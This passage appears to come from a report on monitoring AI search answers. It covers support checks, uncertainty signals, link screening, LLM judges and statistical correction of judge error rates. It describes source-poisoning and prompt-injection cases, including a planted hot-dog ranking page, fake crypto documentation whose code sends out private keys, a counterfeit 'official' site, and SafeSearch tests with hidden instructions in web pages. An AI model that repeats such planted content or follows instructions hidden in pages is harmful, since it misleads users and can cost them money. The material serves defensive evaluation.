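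One Overview named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua that was due to take place later that night. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, claimed that Paul had won. A source check that required most of the cited pages to support the answer would have flagged it, and so would a truth check that used only the time of the fight. A suitable answer would have told the reader that the fight had not happened yet.

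The BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain wrote the planted page. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) reports that he spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on an invented championship in South Dakota, and put himself first. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

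A source check passes this answer because the summary is faithful. A truth check ought to flag it, but a judge that searched the web would have found Germain's page. As Gizmodo points out, interest in the topic was so low that its search trend was a flat line, which made it easy for one page to dominate. Counting supporting pages would not have helped for long either. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that ranked her first, but it did not displace him. Germain suspects that his claim had an advantage because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the article said it was untrue.

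The operator could add a rule that a ranking needs a source independent of the people or companies it ranks. That rule would flag the hot dog answer, but also many others. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, used a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. A milder remedy is to attribute the ranking. "Germain's website ranks him first" is faithful to the source and true, and readers can draw their own conclusions. A source's suitability matters more when the subject is serious. Germain also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study posted by a company.

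In the third case, the answer is right but its citation does not support it. Oumi judged about 91% of Overviews correct, but only 39% both correct and fully supported by their sources. Its test of support was strict, since an Overview failed if even one side remark was unsupported. Oumi also could not see everything that Google's model had read, so the support may sometimes have been in text that the links did not point to. Checking this would require Google's records.

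Whether a correct answer that its citations don't support counts as a failure depends on what the citations are for. If users need only the fact, nothing has gone wrong. But a reader who has to verify a dose before using it cannot do so, and the model may have taken the figure from its training data, which can be out of date. The choice of standard also affects how an operator would judge an update. The Decoder reports that when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy improved, but the share of correct answers that readers could not verify through the links rose from 37% to 56%. A monitor that compared the system with its past record would have reported an improvement if it tracked accuracy and a decline if it tracked verifiability.

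Questions worded by believers in a conspiracy theory test the limits of checking one sentence at a time. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026), Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam describe a Queensland University of Technology study of the theories that aircraft trails are a secret programme to alter the weather ("chemtrails") and that "15-minute cities", a planning model that puts daily needs close to home, are a scheme to control residents. For a week in January 2026, the researchers collected Google's first page of results for neutral queries and for queries that suggested belief, such as "15 minute city segregation".

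The two kinds of query produced notably different Overviews. Most answers to believers' queries rejected the conspiracy theory, though often with little more than the word "misinformation". But 12.5% of the Overviews about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One of these, in reply to "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", said that critics focus on the "control aspect". That sentence may well be true, and a cited page may support it. A judge would have to read the whole answer to notice that it presents the theory as more credible than the evidence supports.

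Google replied that Overviews, like its ordinary results, are meant to find web content that fits "the words in your query". By that standard, a different answer to a differently worded question is expected behaviour. This defence is reasonable when the wording reflects a real difference in what people want to know, but weak when the wording contains a false assumption that the answer repeats. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of Overviews on debate questions, such as whether to restrict meat consumption, opened by taking a side. They object to this lack of neutrality, which is nearly the opposite of the other researchers' objection to false balance. Both objections can be right, but a monitor would need to separate disputes about values from disputes about facts before it could apply either.

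The last case is variation between answers. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, with the same device type and location, and compared the lists of sources. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists, with more weight on the top of the list. Overlap averaged 0.69 for AI Overviews and 0.86 for ordinary results. They then made cosmetic changes to 200 queries, such as turning "what is" into "what's" or removing a question mark. Overlap fell to 0.49 for Overviews and 0.74 for ordinary results. When the sources differed more, the wording of the Overviews tended to differ more too (correlation 0.62).

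The study compared the answers' sources and wording but did not check their accuracy, so it does not show that any of them were wrong. Two different answers about weeds can both be correct and faithful to their own sources. A monitor that reads one answer at a time cannot detect this variation, and one that compares today's sources with yesterday's must allow for an overlap of about 0.69 even when nothing has changed. Repeating a question does give a partial test of accuracy without an answer key. If one run gives a weedkiller dose of 10 millilitres per litre and the next gives 100 for the same product and use, at least one of them is wrong. The test is only partial because two runs that agree could both be repeating the same mistake.

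## Checking a single answer

An inline check can use any of the five standards, but agreement with the cited source suits it best because the system has just retrieved the passages needed to check it.

### A support check, step by step

Suppose the system answers the question about the weedy lawn: "Mix 100 millilitres of the weedkiller into each litre of water and spray the grass. Keep dogs off until it dries. The dandelions will die within two weeks, and you can mow the same day." The answer links to the manufacturer's page. The operator has stored the passage the model read: "Use 10 ml per litre of water. Keep pets off treated grass until dry. Dandelions die in two to three weeks."

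The software first splits the answer into claims, usually with a language model. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) told their model to put one fact in each claim, replace pronouns with full names, and drop headings and repeated facts. The end of the lawn answer becomes "You can mow the lawn on the day you spray it with the weedkiller", which makes sense without the rest of the text.

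Next, the software fetches the text it will check each claim against. The designer has to choose between using only the passage linked to that claim and using all the pages the answer cites. Using all the pages finds more support, but it also passes a claim that another page supports when the claim's own link doesn't.

The judge then labels each claim and gives it a score, which in this example is the judge's estimate of the probability that the passage does not support the claim. The scores are invented.

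| Claim | Wording in the passage | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 100 ml of the weedkiller per litre of water | "Use 10 ml per litre" | Contradicted | 0.97 |
| Keep dogs off the sprayed grass until it dries | "Keep pets off treated grass until dry" | Supported | 0.03 |
| The weedkiller kills dandelions within two weeks | "Dandelions die in two to three weeks" | Partly supported | 0.40 |
| You can mow on the day you spray | Nothing | Omitted | 0.85 |

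The software combines the scores and compares the result with a threshold. The average here is 0.56, above a threshold of 0.5. But if the answer also contained nine harmless claims with scores of 0.03, the average would fall to 0.19, and the tenfold dose would go unflagged. Using the highest score avoids this, since one claim at 0.97 is enough to flag an answer of any length.

The highest score has the opposite weakness, because every extra claim adds a chance of a false alarm. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied contained 12.9 claims on average. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, about 75% of fully supported answers with 13 claims will contain at least one false flag (1 − 0.9^13). A designer can reduce false alarms by setting a strict threshold for claims about doses and a looser one for claims about, say, a product's history.

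Finally, the system shows the answer, revises it or replaces it with a list of links. A revision could change the dose to 10 millilitres and delete the advice about mowing. The software should then check the revised text, since a rewrite can introduce new errors.

### The Washington University audit

Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, applied this kind of check to Google's AI Overviews from the outside. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a location in the United States, each in a fresh browser with no history. More than half the queries were about sport, so they do not represent everything people search for. Google returned an Overview for 7,583 queries (13.7%).

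The researchers downloaded the cited pages and used one model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, both to extract claims and to judge them. The model compared each claim with the full text of every page that the Overview cited, and chose one of five labels:

- Clear (84.6% of claims): a page directly states the claim.
- Vague (4.4%): the pages support it only in broader or less specific terms.
- Ambiguous (1.4%): the pages conflict. Two sources gave different years for the film *Good Grief*, for example.
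- Incorrect (2.7%): a page contradicts the claim. One Overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, but the source said it would only loop around it.
- Omitted (7.0%): no page addresses the claim. One Overview named a ticket seller for the Coachella festival that none of its sources mentioned.

If the last three labels count as failures, 11.0% of 98,020 claims were unsupported, mostly because the sources did not mention them. Of the Overviews that the researchers could check, 41.9% had support for every claim and 64 had support for none.

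Two graduate students, one of them the first author, tested the method by hand. For the splitting step, they read 100 Overviews and the 1,379 claims the model had extracted from them. Only 24 claims were faulty, and none was made up, but the model had left out 273 facts. An inline check with this splitter would therefore skip about one fact in six, which could include the wrong dose.

To check the judging step, the students relabelled 100 claims, 20 from each category, using the same sources. After they settled their disagreements, their labels matched the model's on 98. Both errors were among the 40 supportive labels, where the model had overstated the support, and all 60 failure labels were correct.

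That is a good result, but the sample is small for the category that most affects the total. If 5% of the 87,204 claims the model labelled as supported were actually unsupported, the audit would have missed about 4,400 failures, and the true unsupported rate would be 15.5% instead of 11.0%. The two errors may have been milder, such as confusing vague support with clear support.

Other problems could have made the rate too high. The researchers did not read social media posts or videos, although Overviews often cite them. Even if these sources supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, about 5.3% of all claims would still be unsupported. Changing weather forecasts also affected the rate. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support, largely because forecasts had changed by the time the researchers downloaded the pages. WashU (2026), the university's own summary,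 advises treating 11% as an upper limit for these reasons, though that doesn't account for the judge's leniency. An operator checking inline would avoid the social media and weather problems because it has the text the model used at that moment.

### How often judges are wrong

For a more recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations compiled by OpenAI. They found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements they could check, or an estimated 56.7% after correcting for their checker's errors. Both figures are far below the 94.8% of health claims that Xu and colleagues had found to be supported.

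The studies used different questions, judges and rules for counting support. The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words, much longer than typical searches. Agnoli and colleagues scored only statements that carried a citation, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the Overview cited. Readers can therefore learn little about a service from its support rate unless they also know the questions, the rule for counting support and the judge's error rates.

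Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an open model that Oumi built for checking claims against documents. They compared it with human coders on 100 statements, 33 of which the coders considered unsupported. The reported disagreements imply that HallOumi caught 30 of these 33 and wrongly flagged 16 of the 67 supported statements, or 24%. One statement it caught advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

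General-purpose models did better in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026). In one sample of 101 claims, Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 that a human annotator had marked as unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. A third judge was more lenient. The judges wrongly flagged between three and five of the 55 supported claims. However, the researchers balanced the sample using Gemini's own verdicts, so it contained only about 50 claims that Gemini had passed. By the rule of three, up to 6% of the claims Gemini passes could still be unsupported, and passed claims are the large majority in live traffic.

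Judges are less reliable at explaining what is wrong. *GANDR* (2026) tests a checker for legal answers on 148 claims. The checker caught 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were right, but its choice among four labels matched the annotators' only 45.8% of the time. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), which concerns research papers rather than search, two doctoral students checked 12 claims that a judge had labelled overstated or contradicted. None of the judge's labels had both students' agreement. Xu and colleagues' judge got all 60 of its failure labels right, so the weakness isn't universal. But an operator would need to test its own judge before letting software automatically correct claims labelled "contradicted" and delete those labelled "omitted".

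Two checkers can also give different results for how many claims are unsupported. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two checkers to the same 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search. A specialised model called MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims, and a general-purpose language model flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. An operator that acted only when both flagged a claim would interrupt far fewer answers than one that acted on either flag, but the study does not establish which policy would be more accurate. Both checkers found the highest rate of unsupported claims in answers about finance.

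Some of the disagreement comes from claims that are only partly supported, like the dandelion claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined clinical claims that language models backed with quotations. A judge found that the quotations fully supported 251 of Claude Opus 5's 645 claims and partly supported another 391. The support rate is 38.9% if partial support counts as a failure and 99.5% if it counts as a pass. The operator has to decide whether "within two weeks" is close enough to "two to three weeks", and that decision can affect the number of flags more than the choice of judge does.

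### Signs that the model was unsure

A different kind of check needs no source and looks for signs that the model was uncertain when it wrote the answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes token-level entropy, which is high when the probability is spread across many tokens. If the model gave "10" a probability of 0.5 and "100" a probability of 0.4 when writing a dose, the dose is suspect. But the probability also spreads out when there are several good ways to say the same thing, such as "weedkiller" and "herbicide".

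Semantic entropy avoids that problem by comparing meanings. The system answers the same question several times, and a second model sorts the answers into groups. As *HalluScan* (2026) explains, two answers belong together if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Dividing H by log K, where K is the number of answers, gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose ten runs give a dose of 10 millilitres seven times and 100 millilitres three times. Using natural logarithms, H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3) ≈ 0.61, and the score is 0.61/log 10 ≈ 0.27. The score is 0 if all ten runs agree and 1 if all ten differ.

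Researchers usually rate these signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. *BEACON* (2026) reports only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own and 0.579 for a related method that checks whether repeated answers are consistent. Combining semantic entropy with 30 other features raised the AUROC to 0.825 in the best run. BEACON is a new method that competes with the older ones, so its tests may understate their performance.

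Other results are better, but for a task less like search. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) reports an AUROC of up to 0.887 when models answered from memory. The AUROC was low when the models had a passage to answer from, as in AI search. The paper attributes this to the rarity of errors in that setting. But rare errors make an AUROC less certain and do not by themselves lower it, so the signal may be weaker when the model has a source.

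In AI search, repeated runs may retrieve different pages. Two runs could then report different doses because they retrieved different labels, even if the model would answer consistently from either one. The operator can prevent this by giving every run the same passages, but the check then no longer detects unstable retrieval. Semantic entropy also requires several answers, which makes it slower and more expensive than reading the token probabilities of one.

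Neither signal detects an error that the model makes confidently every time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which combines the two, acknowledges that such errors remain hard to find. Uncertainty signals are therefore better for choosing which answers to examine more closely than for deciding which are safe to show.

### Screening links

An answer can also be dangerous because of where its links lead. In November 2024, a developer lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT Search that directed him to a fake website, which tricked him into sending his private key. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured this risk in ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, TextCortex, Grok, Doubao and Kimi.

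Luo and colleagues distinguish three levels of risk. A "main risk" is a malicious link cited in the answer itself, which puts the user one click from a successful attack. A "warning risk" is a similar link accompanied by an explicit warning or a pointer to the legitimate site. A "source risk" is a malicious link that appears only in the longer source list, which users have to open.

To find such links, the researchers took malicious sites from three security databases, generated keywords from the sites' text, and searched for those keywords. *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found that between 10% (Doubao) and 41% (Grok) of 100 keyword searches produced an answer containing an unflagged malicious link. Because the keywords came from malicious sites, these figures measure how vulnerable the services were, not how often ordinary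 users encountered an attack. Rewording the keywords as a natural question reduced the figure for ChatGPT Search from 12% to 5% but raised it for Kimi from 32% to 40%. The final version of the study found that the AI services were safer than traditional search engines.

The defence is a program that checks a finished answer with two tools. A language model looks for signs of scams and similar risks in the text and adds warnings or safer alternatives, and a detector classifies each link. In the earlier version, the researchers took 70 answers containing main risks, ten from each service. After a language model alone reviewed the text, 64 answers still contained main risks, compared with 12 after the program used both tools. In one case, the language model failed to flag malicious sites offering the messaging app LINE, but the link detector found them, and the program directed the user to official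 app stores.

That first detector used 16 features, such as the form of the address and details of the domain, and it often flagged harmless links. The study reports 368 false flags among 1,069 links. Those counts are doubtful, since they include 138 flagged links for Grok when it had only 70 links in total, but they suggest a high rate of false flags. Luo and colleagues later compared three detectors. One of their own, which uses a language model to read the page's HTML code, had the best balance of catches and false flags.

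The final defence reduced the available information by about 10.7%, which the researchers consider minor. The tests used answers that contained malicious links, so some of that loss may have been worthwhile. But in ordinary use, nearly all links are harmless, and nearly everything the defence removed would be useful to someone.

A detector that reads pages also depends on receiving the same content as the user. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes how conventional scanners fail when malicious sites hide their content from them, a technique called cloaking. Its system treats cloaking as suspicious and investigates the infrastructure behind the site instead of the hidden content.

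### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if the problem it looks for is rare. Let p be the share of bad items, c the share of bad items that the check catches, and f the share of good items that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

If 11% of claims are unsupported, as in the Washington University audit, 1,000 claims will include 110 unsupported ones and 890 supported ones. A check that catches 85% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones would flag about 94 of the 110 and 89 of the 890, so about 51% of its flags would be right. With HallOumi's error rates from the health audit, 32% of flags would be right at the same base rate, because its more frequent false flags outweigh its higher catch rate.

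The same error rates give a very different result on the invented service, where only 1,000 of a million daily answers are harmful. A check for harmful answers would catch 850 of them and wrongly flag 99,900 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right, and if every flag blocked an answer, nearly a tenth of all answers would be blocked despite being harmless.

For at least half the flags to be right, the false flags can't outnumber the 850 true ones, so the false-flag rate can be at most 850/999,000, or about 0.085%.

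| False-flag rate | False flags a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 7.8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 46% |
| 0.085% | about 850 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 89% |

The table is based on a check that catches 85% of harmful answers at every false-flag rate. In practice, an operator usually lowers the false-flag rate by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful answers through.

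Some link detectors come close to the required rate. Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* reports a false-positive rate of 0.1% on 1,000 harmless links, or one link. But with one error in 1,000, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 3,500 harmless examples without a false flag to be confident that the rate was below 0.085%. The false-positive rate is also higher per answer than per link. If each answer has eight links and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of links independently, it will flag about 0.8% of harmless answers, or 8,000 a day on the invented service.

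An operator can make a larger share of flags correct by using the same check only where harm is more common. Suppose 50,000 of the million daily questions concern medicines, chemicals or emergencies, and they account for 900 of the 1,000 harmful answers. Checking only those would produce 765 true flags and 4,910 false ones, so about 13% of flags would be right instead of 0.8%. However, the operator would miss all 100 harmful answers on other topics. The operator can also match the response to the reliability of the flag, since a wrong flag does little damage if it only adds a request to verify the dose, but more if it removes the answer.

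### What passes every check

The calculation above gave the check an 85% chance of catching a harmful answer, but a support check has almost no chance when the answer is harmful because its source is false, as with the hot dog ranking. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this in the earlier version of their paper with an invented cryptocurrency platform. Its documentation contained code that would send a user's private key to the platform's operators. Eight models available on Perplexity reproduced the code exactly and told users where to insert their keys.

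In a second experiment, the researchers built an "official" website about imaginary species and then a copy that also called itself official, reversed some of the facts and warned readers against the original. All eight models treated the copy as authentic, and six used only its content. Comparing the two sites would have revealed a contradiction, but not which site to believe. A link detector might have flagged the copy, though it would have had little evidence against a new site with no history of attacks.

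*SafeSearch* ran 300 tests on search systems built on 17 language models, including tests with misinformation and hidden instructions in web pages. In one configuration, the most vulnerable model gave unsafe answers in 90.5% of attacks. Reminding models to be careful did not reliably prevent unsafe answers.

A support check also does not detect missing context, as in the list of harmless causes of chest pain, but for a different reason. It tests only the claims in the answer, so it cannot detect that a warning was left out. A designer could add a check that looks for warnings in the retrieved passages and confirms that the answer includes them. This would not help with a warning that none of the passages contained.

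Agnoli and colleagues found that omissions were the main weakness of Google's health Overviews. They had GPT-4.1 grade the answers against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, and missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost. The criteria suited somewhat longer answers than Google's, which may have lowered the scores. Support from sources did not predict an answer's quality, since its correlation with the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01.

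A check for missing context would need those criteria, but nobody has written them for a question that a user is typing for the first time. Rules can partly fill this gap. The Overviews gave an appropriately urgent referral for 94.9% of the 413 HealthBench questions that called for an emergency referral. The other 21 or so answers could have matched their sources in every sentence and still failed to tell someone to get help.

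## Measuring the error rate of live answers

An error rate is the share of a service's answers that fail a chosen standard, such as support from the cited pages. An operator can estimate it with an imperfect judge, as long as the operator knows how often the judge is wrong. The operator samples answers, has the judge grade them, corrects the result using answers that people have also graded, and then tests whether any rise in the error rate is larger than chance would produce.

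### Sampling and scoring at Target

The American retailer Target has published a detailed account of the first two steps. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that has run for over six months on the company's product recommendations, search results and promotional offers. The monitor grades ranked products, not written answers, so judging is easier than in AI search. The judge only has to determine whether a product suits a search or goes with another product, without extracting claims or reading cited pages.

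Every four hours, MOSS samples products, retrieves what the site recommends alongside each one, and sends the titles to o3, an OpenAI model that acts as the judge. The judge scores each recommendation from 1 to 10 with a short reason, and a score of 3 or less raises an alert. For low scores, MOSS prompts the judge again to sort the failure into a category, such as a mismatch in product type, a data problem or a limitation of the judge itself, and to suggest a next step. Nesen and colleagues use the scores to select alerts for people to review, not as final verdicts.

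The sample favours popular products, with a minimum weight so that rarely viewed ones also appear, so its average score does not describe the whole catalogue. An AI search operator who oversampled a risky topic would likewise have to undo the weighting to estimate the error rate for the whole service. Suppose answers about medicines make up 2% of traffic but half of the sample, and the judge finds errors in 20% of them and in 8% of the other answers. The plain average is 14%, but the service-wide rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 8%, or about 8.2%.

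To test the judge, two expert reviewers independently labelled 498 product-recommendation pairs without seeing any scores. They agreed on 85.34% of the pairs, and a third expert settled the rest. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.489. It equals (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here c was 71.1%, because most recommendations were acceptable, so even careless reviewers would often have agreed. In the final labels, 87 pairs (17.5%) were rated poor.

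On the 419 pairs for which Nesen and colleagues report the deployed judge's results, its precision (the share of flags that were right) was 0.529 and its recall (the share of poor recommendations that it flagged) was 0.584. These figures imply that it caught 45 of 77 poor recommendations, missed 32 and wrongly flagged 40 acceptable ones. An earlier prompt for the same model had done better on nearly every measure:

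| | Earlier prompt | Deployed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.574 | 0.529 |
| Recall | 0.753 | 0.584 |
| Acceptable recommendations wrongly flagged | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Share of all pairs flagged | 24.1% | 20.3% |

Target deployed the weaker prompt because software could read its output more reliably and it produced few enough alerts for the reviewers to handle. The prompt also improved precision for related products, the most common type of recommendation, from 0.674 to 0.757. For substitutes, however, recall fell by half, from 0.632 to 0.316. The same wording reduced the AUROC of a different judge, GPT-5, from 0.836 to 0.528, barely better than guessing. An operator who changes the judge therefore has to test the prompt again.

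Precision can also make a judge look better than it is when many of the items are poor. On 466 search results, 39.9% of them poor, o3 reached a precision of 0.762 and a recall of 0.914. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 19% of the acceptable results, a higher rate than for recommendations. If poor results had made up as small a share as in the recommendation test, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 0.52, because of the base-rate effect described in the previous section.

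### Watching the judge, and two faults it found

A judge's supplier can replace the model without notice, which may change the scores even if the products stay the same. After each run, MOSS therefore compares the average score and the alert rate for each type of recommendation with those of the past seven days, or about 42 runs. It issues a warning if the score drops by 1.5 points or the alert rate rises by 15 percentage points, and a critical alert at 2.5 points or 25 percentage points. A sudden gain of 2 points also triggers an alert, because faulty data is a more likely cause than real improvement. To detect slow decline, another check compares the past seven days with the past 30 and warns at a gap of 1 point or 10 percentage points.

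These checks cannot distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the shop. Nesen and colleagues intend them to complement a second method, rescoring a fixed set of old pairs, where any change in the scores must come from the judge. They chose the thresholds using their own judgement and have not yet measured how quickly the checks detect a problem or how often they raise false alarms.

The thresholds may be too loose for AI search. If the alert rate rose from 10% to 20% and stayed there, neither check on that rate would issue a warning. The jump is less than 15 percentage points, and the gap between the past seven days and the past 30 would peak at about 7.7 points, because the 30 days include those seven.

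MOSS has revealed two confirmed defects. In one, alerts about related products were concentrated among rarely viewed items in a few categories. Engineers traced them to faulty statistics in the collaborative filtering, which recommends products based on other shoppers' behaviour. The items had so little traffic that total clicks and sales could easily have hidden the problem. An overall error rate can also hide a fault. If the error rate for medicines doubled from 10% to 20%, but medicines made up only 2% of answers, the overall rate would rise by just 0.2 percentage points.

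The other defect affected bundles, sets of products that people might buy together. The site was filling empty places with unsuitable items, and recommended an adult horror paperback alongside a children's board book. The alerts led to work on new algorithms, which engineers compared with the old ones on 99 products. The alert rate fell from 41.6% to 9.8%, but the new version also recommended about a third as many products. By the judge's count, poor recommendations fell from about 414 to 34, and acceptable ones from about 581 to 314. An AI search operator could also reduce its error rate by answering fewer questions, but it would lose acceptable answers too.

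### Judges of written answers

For written answers, the error rate measured by a model judge can be far from the one measured by people. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's grades with those of NIST-trained assessors on answers from 45 systems. Both graded whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. On 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's grades, and they gave the same grade as the model for 56% of 6,742 sentences. The assessors found no support for 2,338 of these sentences (35%), while GPT-4o found no support for 1,211 (18%).

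GPT-4o still ranked the systems in much the same order as the assessors did. It was therefore better at identifying the stronger of two systems than at measuring how often either one failed. A ranking is enough for choosing between versions, but an operator with a fixed limit on errors needs the actual error rate.

The assessors made mistakes too. When another person regraded a sample of the disagreements without seeing either grade, that person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle of a passage, and others had apparently relied on what they already knew. A model's measured error rate also depends on which person's grades it is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, but at most five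 that another annotator considered supported, in separate samples of about 100 claims.

On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise may have come from assessors deferring to the model. An operator who collects human grades to find the judge's mistakes should therefore hide the judge's grades from the assessors.

Newer judges have some of the same problems. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's average score for support by the retrieved text was 1.667, close to the human average of 1.632. Its average score for correctness was 1.442, compared with 1.240 from people. A monitor with this judge would measure support fairly well on average but would underestimate how many answers were wrong. Even on support, the judge and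 people often disagreed about individual answers (kappa was only 0.40).

Judges can do much better when the labels are clear. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in language models that search the web, used GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, as its judge. The judge's kappa with the majority vote of three human annotators ranged from 0.788 to 0.879. The annotators also agreed closely with one another, which suggests that the categories were easy to apply.

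A new judge can make an unchanged service seem much worse. *EJAI* (2026) evaluated an AI system that answers questions about data centres and environmental justice, and graded the same baseline answers with GPT-4o and with Astra, a newer OpenAI model. GPT-4o rated 98.4% of claims as faithful to their sources and Astra rated 90.6%, so the measured error rate rose almost sixfold. Greater accuracy does not fully explain the gap, because in the sample that people also checked, both human raters had accepted 15 of the 18 claims that only Astra flagged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had warned that absolute scores may become unstable when the judge changes. Before switching judges, an operator can have both grade the same stored answers to see how much the switch itself changes the error rate.

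Small edits to the judge's prompt can have an even larger effect. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the examples shown to a judge as it graded a fixed set of answers to questions about videos. Measured accuracy rose by as much as 26.8 percentage points when most of the examples were accepted answers, but it did not fall when a similar majority were rejected. The study covered only one judge, but it shows how a prompt edit could hide a real rise in errors.

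Adding more judges does not ensure an accurate error rate. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that taking a majority vote when judges disagree does not establish whether the verdict is correct. Five lenient judges, for example, would agree on a rate that is too low. The paper proposes comparing the judges' verdicts with answers that people have checked.

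### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines many automated grades with a few from people. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 randomly chosen answers and flags 12% as wrong. People and the judge both read another 200 random answers, and the judge flags 11% while people flag 8%. The judge's rate on those 200 is 3 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate of the service's error rate is 12% − (11% − 8%) = 9%.

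In symbols, the estimate is

p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷ − Y)

where p̂ is the share that the judge flags in the large sample and m is the number of answers that people also read. For each of those, Ŷ is 1 if the judge flags it and Y is 1 if people do, and otherwise they are 0. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided that the answers people read are a random selection and that people grade them correctly.

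The precision of the estimate does depend on the judge. Its standard error, a measure of how far it would typically vary from sample to sample, is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + Var(Ŷ − Y)/m ]

where n is the size of the large sample and p is the judge's flag rate. Among the 200 answers, the judge flags 22 and people flag 16. If the judge catches all 16 and wrongly flags six more, the two disagree on six answers. But they could disagree on 14 and produce the same totals, if the judge wrongly flags ten answers and misses four.

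| Answers on which they disagree | False flags | Misses | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 14 | 10 | 4 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 2.25 |
| Human labels alone | – | – | 1.92 |

A judge with six disagreements is about as useful as another 270 human labels. One with 14 hardly helps, and one with 20 makes the estimate less certain than the human labels alone. All three have the same average error, so an operator who only compares each judge's total with the human total could not tell them apart.

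Having the judge read more answers barely reduces the standard error. With six disagreements between the judge and the human labels, increasing the large sample from 10,000 answers to a million would reduce it only from 1.25 to 1.21 points. Doubling the human labels to 400, with the same rate of disagreement, would reduce it to 0.91. Without the correction, the judge's 12% would have a standard error of just 0.32 points, but it would estimate how often the judge marks answers as wrong rather than how often they are wrong.

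A tuned version of the method protects against poor judges. It starts from the human rate and adds only part of the judge's information:

human rate + λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the small one)

With λ = 1 this gives 8% + (12% − 11%) = 9%, as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. In the case with 14 disagreements, the best value of λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 8.5% with a standard error of about 1.6 points instead of 1.89. In large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone. With very few labels it can be less precise, and the software from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human labels. The paper's simulations also showed that ordinary tests on uncorrected judge scores report differences that do not exist.

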